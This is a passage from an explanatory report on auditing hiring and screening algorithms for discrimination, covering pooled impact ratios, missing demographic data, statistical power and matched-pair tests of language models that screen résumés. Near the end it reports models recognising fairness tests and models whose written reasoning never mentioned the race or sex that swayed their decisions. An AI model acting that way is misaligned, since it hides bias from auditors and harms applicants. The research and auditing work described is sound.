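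The two teams studied different people, so the later results do not show that Wilson and colleagues made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues tested whether a model satisfied the rule on the reference group, before anyone had applied for the job, while Bommasani and colleagues studied the actual applicants. Suppose a model passes 55% of white people and 50% of Black people in the reference group, a ratio of 0.91. The job then attracts white applicants who play the games much as the firm's current staff do, and 70% of them pass, while Black applicants still pass at 50%. The ratio falls to 0.71 even though the model is unchanged.

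Wilson and colleagues saw this danger and wrote that they could not audit whether the reference group resembled real applicants, and that the bias tests might be flawed if it did not. They were partly reassured because pymetrics said that it retested deployed models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. But the agreed scope of the audit excluded those retests, so nobody outside the company had examined the one check that could have caught what Bommasani and colleagues later found. Neither team reports how many models pymetrics withdrew.

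Pymetrics' own manual required a separate adverse impact analysis for each combination of position and location. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reproduces these instructions. The aggregate results that pymetrics published were much coarser.

Sarah Bana, who co-led the 2026 study, told HR Dive that the disparities were a surprise because the vendor had seemed likely to be an example of best practice. She added that buyers who read that a product has passed an audit tend to take this at face value. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the researchers dispute the vendor's decision to pool, not its arithmetic. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

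### What the pymetrics data cannot settle

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the affected applications. The data end in 2022 and do not cover the models in use today. Many applicants lived outside the United States (London was the most common city), where the four-fifths rule is a benchmark without legal force. Clients used the scores differently, and some used more than two categories, which the study reduced to yes or no.

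Bommasani and colleagues also could not judge whether the games predict job performance, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller disparity. Their results therefore do not settle the later steps of a disparate-impact claim.

Stanford HAI goes further than the paper when it says these tools "increase racial bias". Supporting that claim would require a comparison with how the same employers would have screened the same people without pymetrics. Nobody has made that comparison, so human screeners might have done better or worse.

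Bommasani and colleagues also found that people who failed one pymetrics screen were unusually likely to fail the others, a pattern that a position-by-position audit would have missed. Among applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If four unrelated screens each rejected 42% of applicants, the pymetrics average, about 3% would fail all four. The researchers also used a more careful baseline, based on the pass rates of the positions people actually applied to, and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They found no such excess in a large earlier experiment with fictitious résumés sent to 108 American companies.

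One likely reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Different employers may therefore be judging the same 25 minutes of play, and 42 of the models were used by more than one employer. The best-known figure from this part of the study is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed every screen, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. The study also had no measure of ability, so some of them may have been poor candidates for every position they applied to. Still, an auditor who studies each job in isolation could not detect the pattern, because finding it requires records that follow the same person from one employer to the next.

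### Barcelona's seven stages

Pooling can also merge the stages of a single hiring process. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women register with an employment agency. The agency shortlists 100 men and 75 women, and employers hire 20 of each. The impact ratio is 1 from registration to hiring, but 0.75 at the shortlist. Equal hiring does not help the women who missed an interview because they were not shortlisted.

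There is a similar contrast in data from Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, an auditing firm, and so has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that organisations need broader and more frequent evaluation. The work was part of an EU-funded research project.

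The audit divides the agency's process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

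Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists look different once Galdón-Clavell separates the vacancies by salary and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
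| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time vacancies but worse in the others. The gaps in mid-salary, high-salary and full-time vacancies were too large to be due to chance, even though the high-salary ratio was above 0.8. Some sectors had much wider gaps. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where they were already the majority, their share rose.

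The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over in the data, although people of that age make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. This gap would not appear in any impact ratio, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell could notice it only by comparing the candidates with the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

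The near-equal hiring total is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist. The salary figures are also incomplete. Across all vacancies, the agency shortlisted 11.89% of men, higher than the men's rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries. The data also contain no information on skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women.

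The audit describes seven stages but has figures for only a few points, mainly registration, matching, shortlisting and hiring. These figures can show that a gap had appeared by the time the agency drew up its shortlists, but not whether the analyst or the platform caused it. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also kept no record of the search terms or the people the platform left out.

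Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under New York's Local Law 144 would have cleared this system. That slightly overstates the case, because the law also covers early screening, so an auditor might have looked at the shortlists. But the law would not have required the auditor to separate full-time from part-time jobs, or well-paid from badly paid ones, and separating them showed where women lost out.

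### Which decisions to count together

An audit should compare people who competed for the same job at the same stage. Those applicants faced the same model and cut-off score, so a difference in their pass rates is evidence about that decision. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 in job B also knows which screen to investigate, whereas a vendor can't tell from a pooled ratio of 0.90 which model to repair.

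American guidelines have also long taken this approach. Bommasani and colleagues cite a rule that measures adverse impact job by job, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells its members that US employment law already requires position-by-position analysis. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review notes that, according to the EEOC, rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

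New York's rule, by contrast, seems to allow pooling. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the rule's worked example, in which a vendor supplies records from several employers, appears to merge all the data before computing the ratios. An employer with jobs A and B could follow that example and publish a ratio of 1.

Vendors can argue for pooling because many employers hire too few people for any one job to yield a meaningful ratio, and combining their records provides a larger sample. Of the 1,746 positions in the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues could test only 772 for adverse impact on Black applicants, so they could not determine whether the other 974 were fair. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms, and correcting for these reduced the number of flagged positions from 136 to 82.

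Dividing applicants into smaller groups can also inflate measured adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues combined race with sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Some of that increase may be real, but some is arithmetic. The highest selection rate among groups defined by race and sex is always at least as high as the highest among groups defined by race alone, so the other groups' ratios to the highest rate tend to fall.

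An auditor can keep these costs down by starting with the positions that have the most applicants. Just under a quarter of the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants accounted for 80% of the affected applications. The auditor can reasonably combine jobs that are too small to test alone if they are at the same employer, use the same model and cut-off, and attract similar applicants, as long as the audit states which jobs went into each figure.

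A vendor or regulator may still want one number for the whole system. To get it, the auditor can calculate the shortfall in each job and add up the shortfalls for each group, as Bommasani and colleagues did, without letting a surplus in one job cancel a shortfall in another. For jobs A and B, that gives 100 white applicants and 100 Black applicants who would have passed at the other group's rate, even though the pooled ratio showed no disparity.

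Separating the stages takes more work because employers have to keep records that many do not have. Barcelona Activa would need to log its analysts' search terms, the filters they used and the candidates they never saw. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants for each position past the algorithm and see how they fare. This is even more demanding, because employers would have to interview candidates the software would have rejected.

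## Missing demographic data and small samples

Auditors often lack records of which group each applicant belongs to, partly because the law restricts collecting this information. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also forbids them to ask about it for most loans other than mortgages (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*). The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer. Even where employers may ask for demographic information, some don't, and some applicants decline to answer.

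Some organisations treat their lack of demographic data as a safeguard against discrimination. In 2023, journalists asked DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, whether its fraud checks singled out ethnic minorities. "We don't know what a student's background is," a spokesman replied, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). That was true, but official statistics later showed that the checks fell far more heavily on students with a non-European background.

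### How far missing applicants can move the ratio

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much missing data could change the results of New York's audits. Suppose the auditor does not know the group of *x* applicants. If all of them belonged to one group, that group's selection rate would lie between two bounds:

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

The employer rejected all *x* people at the lower bound and selected all of them at the upper one.

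Suppose 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The audit leaves those 200 out and reports rates of 0.5 and 0.45, an impact ratio of 0.9. If all 200 were women, the women's rate would be between 180/600 = 0.30, if none of the 200 advanced, and 380/600 = 0.63, if all did. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would then be between 0.6 and 1.27. At the top of that range, men would be the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.79.

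The full range is slightly wider, because this one keeps the men's rate fixed. If the 200 could be any mix of men and women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.41 times the men's.

Of the 116 New York audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked this data for far more applicants than they had it for. Ogbanufe (2026) found in *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* that the share of applicants with missing data ranged from under 3% to over 50%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for the impact ratios where they could, and 70% of those ratios could have been below 0.8.

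That figure depends on the unlikely assumption that everyone missing belongs to the same group. If the missing applicants instead have the same group proportions as the known ones, the figure drops to 28%. In the example, 100 of the 200 would then be women, and the ratio could range from 0.72 to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues doubt this assumption too, because people who withhold their race or sex may differ from people who state it. Both percentages describe what the missing data could hide, not how many tools have an adverse impact.

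Gerchick and colleagues also recommend publishing the selection rate of the applicants who did not answer, which the employer always knows. This is of limited help. Suppose 90 of the 200 advanced, a rate of 0.45 that looks normal. The 90 could still all be men and the other 110 all women, which would put the ratio at 0.60. To narrow the range much further, the auditor has to find out the demographics of the applicants who did not answer.

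### Asking applicants

The most direct remedy is to ask everyone for their demographic information, explain why, and keep the answers away from the people and software making the decision. The main risk is that willingness to answer depends on the outcome. Suppose 250 of 500 women advance, and the employer sends out its questionnaire afterwards. If 80% of the successful women reply but only 40% of the rejected ones do, the records will contain 200 successes among 300 women, a selection rate of 67% instead of 50%. Asking when people apply avoids this error, though some will still decline to answer.

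### Inferring race from names and addresses

Where nobody has asked, American analysts often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood with the frequency of their surname in each racial group, both taken from the census. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula:

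P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place)

A surname might be carried by 6 in 1,000 Black people and 2 in 1,000 white people. In a neighbourhood that is 20% Black and 80% white, multiplying each rate by the group's share of residents gives 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.0012 and 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016, so a resident with that surname has a 0.0012/0.0028 = 43% chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 40% white, the chance is 82%.

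The formula assumes that surnames within a racial group do not vary by place. McCartan and colleagues note that this assumption fails for the census category "Asian", which covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names. Still, researchers have generally found the probabilities accurate.

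Accurate probabilities of race can still produce a badly wrong estimate of disparity. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of being Black, another 1,000 each have a 20% chance, and everyone else is white. If these probabilities are exactly right, the first set contains 800 Black applicants and the second contains 200. An employer advances 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.6, so it advances 340 people from the first set and 460 from the second.

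An analyst who knows only the probabilities counts each person in the first set as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The estimated rate is (0.8 × 340 + 0.2 × 460)/1,000 = 36.4% for Black applicants and 43.6% for white applicants. The estimated ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The analyst has counted part of every white applicant's success toward the Black group's rate, and part of every Black applicant's failure toward the white group's rate.

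McCartan and colleagues prove that this weighting understates the gap whenever one race does worse than the other among people with the same surname and address. They measured the effect in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the standard estimate was 24.1. Some analysts instead assign each person to a single race, for example by counting someone with a 61% probability of being Black as Black. This also produces errors, but their direction is harder to predict.

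Their own correction raised the North Carolina estimate to 48.5 points. The correction assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. This assumption is reasonable for party registration but risky for hiring, since software that marks down applicants with distinctively Black surnames would violate it.

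BISG also needs census tables that few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that doesn't need a table of surnames by race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which applies BISG to LinkedIn members, acknowledges that its disparity estimates can be biased. New York's ban on inferred data prevents false reassurance, but it also removes a useful warning of disparities. Errors in inferred data usually make a disparity look smaller than it is, so an inferred ratio of 0.6 deserves urgent investigation, but one of 0.9 does not rule out bias.

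### Linking to official statistics: the DUO audit

DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and it checks whether they really do. From 2012 to 2023 it gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then worked through the list of scored students and decided whom to investigate.

Early inquiries into bias could use only surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024 the national statistics office, which holds records of where people and their parents were born, supplied figures on more than 300,000 grant recipients. It released only group totals for each step of the process, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld totals for groups smaller than ten. DUO and its auditors therefore never learned the origin of any individual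 student.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, reports in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) that in 2014 the risk profile labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. Among students the profile had rated low-risk, staff still selected those with a non-European migration background 1.8 times as often.

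The government had already apologised on the basis of the earlier evidence, and the minister told parliament that the bias now looked even more pronounced. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the compensation plan at €61 million. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether misuse was really more common in one group, because DUO mostly found misuse where it looked and its random sample of students was too small.

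Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the bias without data on origin. They used software to sort 214,599 students into clusters by education, age and distance, and to search for clusters with unusually many high-risk labels. In one cluster, the profile had labelled 50% of students high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Based on the official statistics, an estimated 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

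This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. DUO had calculated the scores from the same three characteristics, so some clusters were bound to score high. Only the official statistics showed that the high-scoring cluster contained so many students with a migration background. Clustering can suggest where to look, and Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human experts.

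### What EU law now permits

The EU's data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them, so European organisations have less excuse for lacking that data. The AI Act originally made an exception that let providers (roughly, vendors) of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias.

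The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved that exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The stated reason is that deployers can cause bias too, and that ordinary systems, such as those that score applications for permits, can also discriminate. The use must be "strictly necessary", a standard that negotiators restored during the talks, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

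1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. It restricts access to authorised people and documents that access.
4. It does not let other parties receive or access the data.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
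6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a only gives deployers a permission, and the text states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. A deployer can therefore choose not to check for bias without breaching this article.

The conditions also make independent checking harder. Read literally, the fourth would stop an outside auditor from seeing the sensitive records, so the organisation's own staff might have to run the auditor's calculations. The fifth could destroy the evidence needed to confirm a correction. The first favours arrangements like the Dutch one, because an organisation that can get anonymous group totals from a statistics office will struggle to show that it needs to collect ethnicity data itself.

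### How many applicants a test needs

With complete records, the auditor still has to decide whether a gap could be due to chance. The standard tool is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups had equal chances of selection, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so auditors usually call a result outside that range statistically significant.

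If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the pooled rate p is 0.45 and z is 0.1/0.070 = 1.42. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same observed rates, z is 4.5, and chance is not a credible explanation.

A non-significant result is often just a sign of too few applicants. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

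n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With selection rates of 50% and 40%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 people per group. The number rises steeply for more selective jobs, even when the impact ratio stays at 0.8.

| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 20% | 16% | about 1,400 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
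| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |

An employer that interviews one applicant in twenty would thus need more than 13,000 applicants for a single job to have a good chance of detecting a ratio of 0.8. Even the average position in the pymetrics data had less than a fifth of that number. For most jobs, then, an audit that finds "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that no difference exists.

For the 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with both a severe disparity and no disparity. An auditor who publishes that interval gives readers much more information than one who reports only a pass. But the interval accounts only for chance variation. More applicants will narrow it, but if the sex of a fifth of them is unknown, the range due to missing data will stay as wide as before.

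### Testing many jobs at once

Auditing each job separately creates the opposite problem, because an auditor who tests 100 fair jobs at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which Holstege and colleagues used for their clusters, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the auditor would flag a job only if its p-value were below 0.0005. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had equal chances. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real disparities.

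The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs, typically to 5%. The auditor ranks the jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares each p-value with its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The auditor then finds the last job whose p-value is no higher than this threshold, and flags it and every job ranked above it. With ten jobs, the top of the list might look like this:

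| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.030 | No |

The auditor would flag five jobs without a correction and only two with Bonferroni. The less strict method suits a first screening, because a false alarm only leads to a closer look at one job, while a missed disparity may continue for years. With either correction, adding jobs that show no disparity makes the others harder to flag. The auditor should therefore set the list of tests before seeing any results. Otherwise, a client could hide a disparity in one job by adding dozens of jobs that show none.

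### Groups too small to test

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that New York's 2% rule, which lets auditors omit impact ratios for small groups, excludes some of the people most exposed to bias from audits. By their figures, Native American women and men each make up about 0.1% of New York City's population, and women and men of two or more races make up 1.8% and 1.6%. An audit that combines race with sex could therefore omit more than 230,000 residents.

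Replacing the 2% rule with a minimum number of people would make more sense than their proposal to abolish it, because a ratio based on a dozen people is nearly meaningless. The rule's main flaw is its use of a percentage. Two per cent of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, which is plenty for many tests, while 2% of 1,000 is only 20. The counts and a confidence interval should still be published for every group below the minimum. The z-test is unreliable for very small numbers, so the auditor should instead use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly.

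An auditor can also combine evidence from many jobs without pooling the applicants. Suppose 20 jobs each attract 10 Native American applicants among hundreds of others, and each job advances half of all its applicants. No single job has enough Native American applicants to test. If they had the same chances as everyone else, about 5 should advance in each job, or 100 in total. If only 75 do, the shortfall is about 3.5 standard deviations, too large to blame on chance. Because this method compares people only with others who applied for the same job, it avoids the distortions of a pooled ratio. It can still miss disparities when a group does badly in some jobs and unusually well in others.

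Disability is harder to audit by comparing selection rates, because few employers have the data and the category includes people who face quite different obstacles. A video interview that scores speech may penalise an applicant with a stammer and have no effect on one who uses a wheelchair. A single selection rate for disabled applicants would average the two together, even if all of them had disclosed their disability.

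## Which test methods detect which kinds of discrimination

Besides comparing selection rates, auditors and researchers use at least five other methods to test a system for discrimination. These methods need different evidence and miss different kinds of discrimination.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of real outcomes | Real decisions and each person's group | Selection rates and impact ratios | The cause of a gap, and unequal treatment that cancels out |
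| Matched-pair test | A way to submit invented cases | How often a name or other signal changes the decision | Neutral requirements that exclude more of one group |
| Benchmark test on prepared data | Access to the model and a ready-made set of cases | Scores by group under controlled conditions | Problems specific to the real applicants, job or settings |
| Comparison of errors with later outcomes | Predictions, and what later happened to the same people | Each group's error rate | Mistakes about people whose later outcome nobody observes |
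| Inspection of the model and its target | The code, the inputs and the outcome the model learned to predict | What the model uses and what it predicts | Effects on people the model has not yet assessed |
| Review of documents | Policies, specifications and audit reports | Missing checks and unsupported claims | Anything that nobody wrote down |

No published study appears to have compared these methods on the same deployed system, so it is unknown which detects the most discrimination in practice. The closest case is pymetrics. Its models passed an outside inspection, and Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in real outcomes, but the two teams studied different people. The table therefore shows what each method can detect in principle.

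### Matched pairs and the human baseline

In a matched-pair test, the tester submits cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Most jobs received four applications with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones. The researchers assigned schools, work histories and ages at random, so they could not explain a consistent difference in how employers responded to the two sets of names.

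Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other details. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against applicants with Black names, while limiting the expected share of false alarms among those firms to 5%.

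The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Averaging across employers hid these differences, just as pooling jobs does.

Researchers often use these results as a human baseline for AI, although some of the employers may have used software to screen applications. The gaps were similar across the outside companies that run employers' hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably do not explain why some firms discriminated more than others.

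The experiment measured only an employer's first contact with an applicant. It also could not detect adverse impact from personality tests and similar assessments, because the researchers gave every fictitious applicant passing answers.

### Why matched pairs and impact ratios can disagree

Taken together, the employers in this experiment would have passed the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.92 (23.0 / 25.1). But the 2.1-percentage-point gap in contact rates amounts to nearly 900 lost contacts across almost 42,000 applications with Black names.

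A matched-pair test can detect unequal treatment even when the impact ratio is 1. Suppose 50 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants meet a job's requirements. The software advances all 50 qualified white applicants but rejects 10 of the qualified Black applicants because of their names. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. A matched-pair test would reveal that the software advances those 10 applications when they carry white names.

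Impact ratios can reveal discrimination that matched-pair tests miss when a neutral requirement excludes more of one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, for example, the employer required a high school diploma. If 70 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants have a diploma, the impact ratio is 0.57. A matched-pair test that changes only the name on an application finds no difference, because the name does not affect whether the applicant has a diploma.

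*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) found the same effect in software. Barach's method replaces a person's sex, race and age with those of the favoured group, scores the person again and flags any decision that changes. In one test, a model used census records to sort people by income. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to parity, because education, working hours and type of employment also differed between the groups. The records were not job applications, so the result illustrates the mechanism but not its size in hiring.

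A vendor that publishes a matched-pair test showing no difference within pairs has provided evidence about disparate treatment but almost none about adverse impact. Names are also irrelevant to some tools, such as pymetrics' games, so varying them doesn't test those tools.

### Language models that screen résumés

Matched-pair tests are cheap to run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 models. They gave each model 6,006 real job postings, with four pairs of invented candidates for each. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

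Only pairs in which the two candidates receive different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The white name won in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points. This matches the human baseline. (Gao and colleagues describe it as larger than the human gap, but they quote that gap as 1.6 points.)

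McNemar's test checks whether such a result could be chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, 953 and 443, which give a value of about 186, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. A test of only 100 pairs would have missed the bias, because only about six pairs would have produced different answers, perhaps four favouring the white name and two the Black one.

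Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The apparent reversal between generations rests on a single model from before 2024, but the later results show that nobody can assume which group a model will favour.

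Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models scored applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The hiring data were good enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage data were not.

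The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. The candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

The models gave four applications the same rank when only the names differed. When asked the purpose of such a request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. But this kind of test cannot show how a model treats real applicants, whose applications are never identical.

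Results also depend on which output the tester measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female versions, whereas the later models in Gao and colleagues' study mostly favoured women for interviews. The five models also recommended jobs. GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the male and female versions overlapped only partly, but across the models the men's lists tilted only slightly towards management.

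Some of the salary gap came from wording, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. When Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A tester who changes several signals at once can measure their combined effect but cannot tell which one caused it.

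Tests that change only the name can miss discrimination triggered by other cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the prose of résumés without names still revealed people's identity, and in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. Names also signal different things in different countries. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one study in India found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

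### When realistic job details bring out bias

Most of these experiments give the model much less information than an employer would. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether this matters. With a simple prompt that asked the model to screen a candidate and warned it against discrimination, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then kept the warnings and added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page.

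GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates when given details about the company Meta. The gap for Mistral Small, a smaller model, grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Meta's text mentioned diversity, but removing those phrases made little difference to the gaps.

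When Karvonen and Marks asked the models to reason in writing before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an auditor who read those explanations would not have detected the discrimination.

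In the models whose internal workings they could edit, the researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by neutralising the patterns that represented race and sex. This is good evidence that those models were using race and sex rather than some accidental feature of the names. The experiments left out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions in most cases.

Later research partly repeats the finding. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused the résumé data with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model proposed features that might affect decisions, and the researchers tested each by adding it to or removing it from the applications. Every model showed at least one gap in favour of women or Black candidates that its reasoning seldom mentioned. These gaps were between 2.7 and 5.1 points. The method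 also found that one model preferred Spanish speakers, which a tester who only changed names would not have looked for. In Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women even when told to ignore name and gender.

The newest models tested may have improved. GPT-5.4-mini and the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study showed no significant gaps, but both teams used short, plain prompts and mostly turned off the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks got similar results from plain prompts before they added the company details. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of their realistic test on the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether the newer models would show gaps in it.

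An employer uses a model through a vendor's product, which adds instructions, a scoring scale and a cut-off, and the employer adds a job description. A tester should therefore submit matched pairs through the finished product with the employer's settings, just as Kline and colleagues submitted applications through employers' own websites. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several question formats and planting a known disparity to check that the test can detect it.

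### Benchmarks built from prepared data

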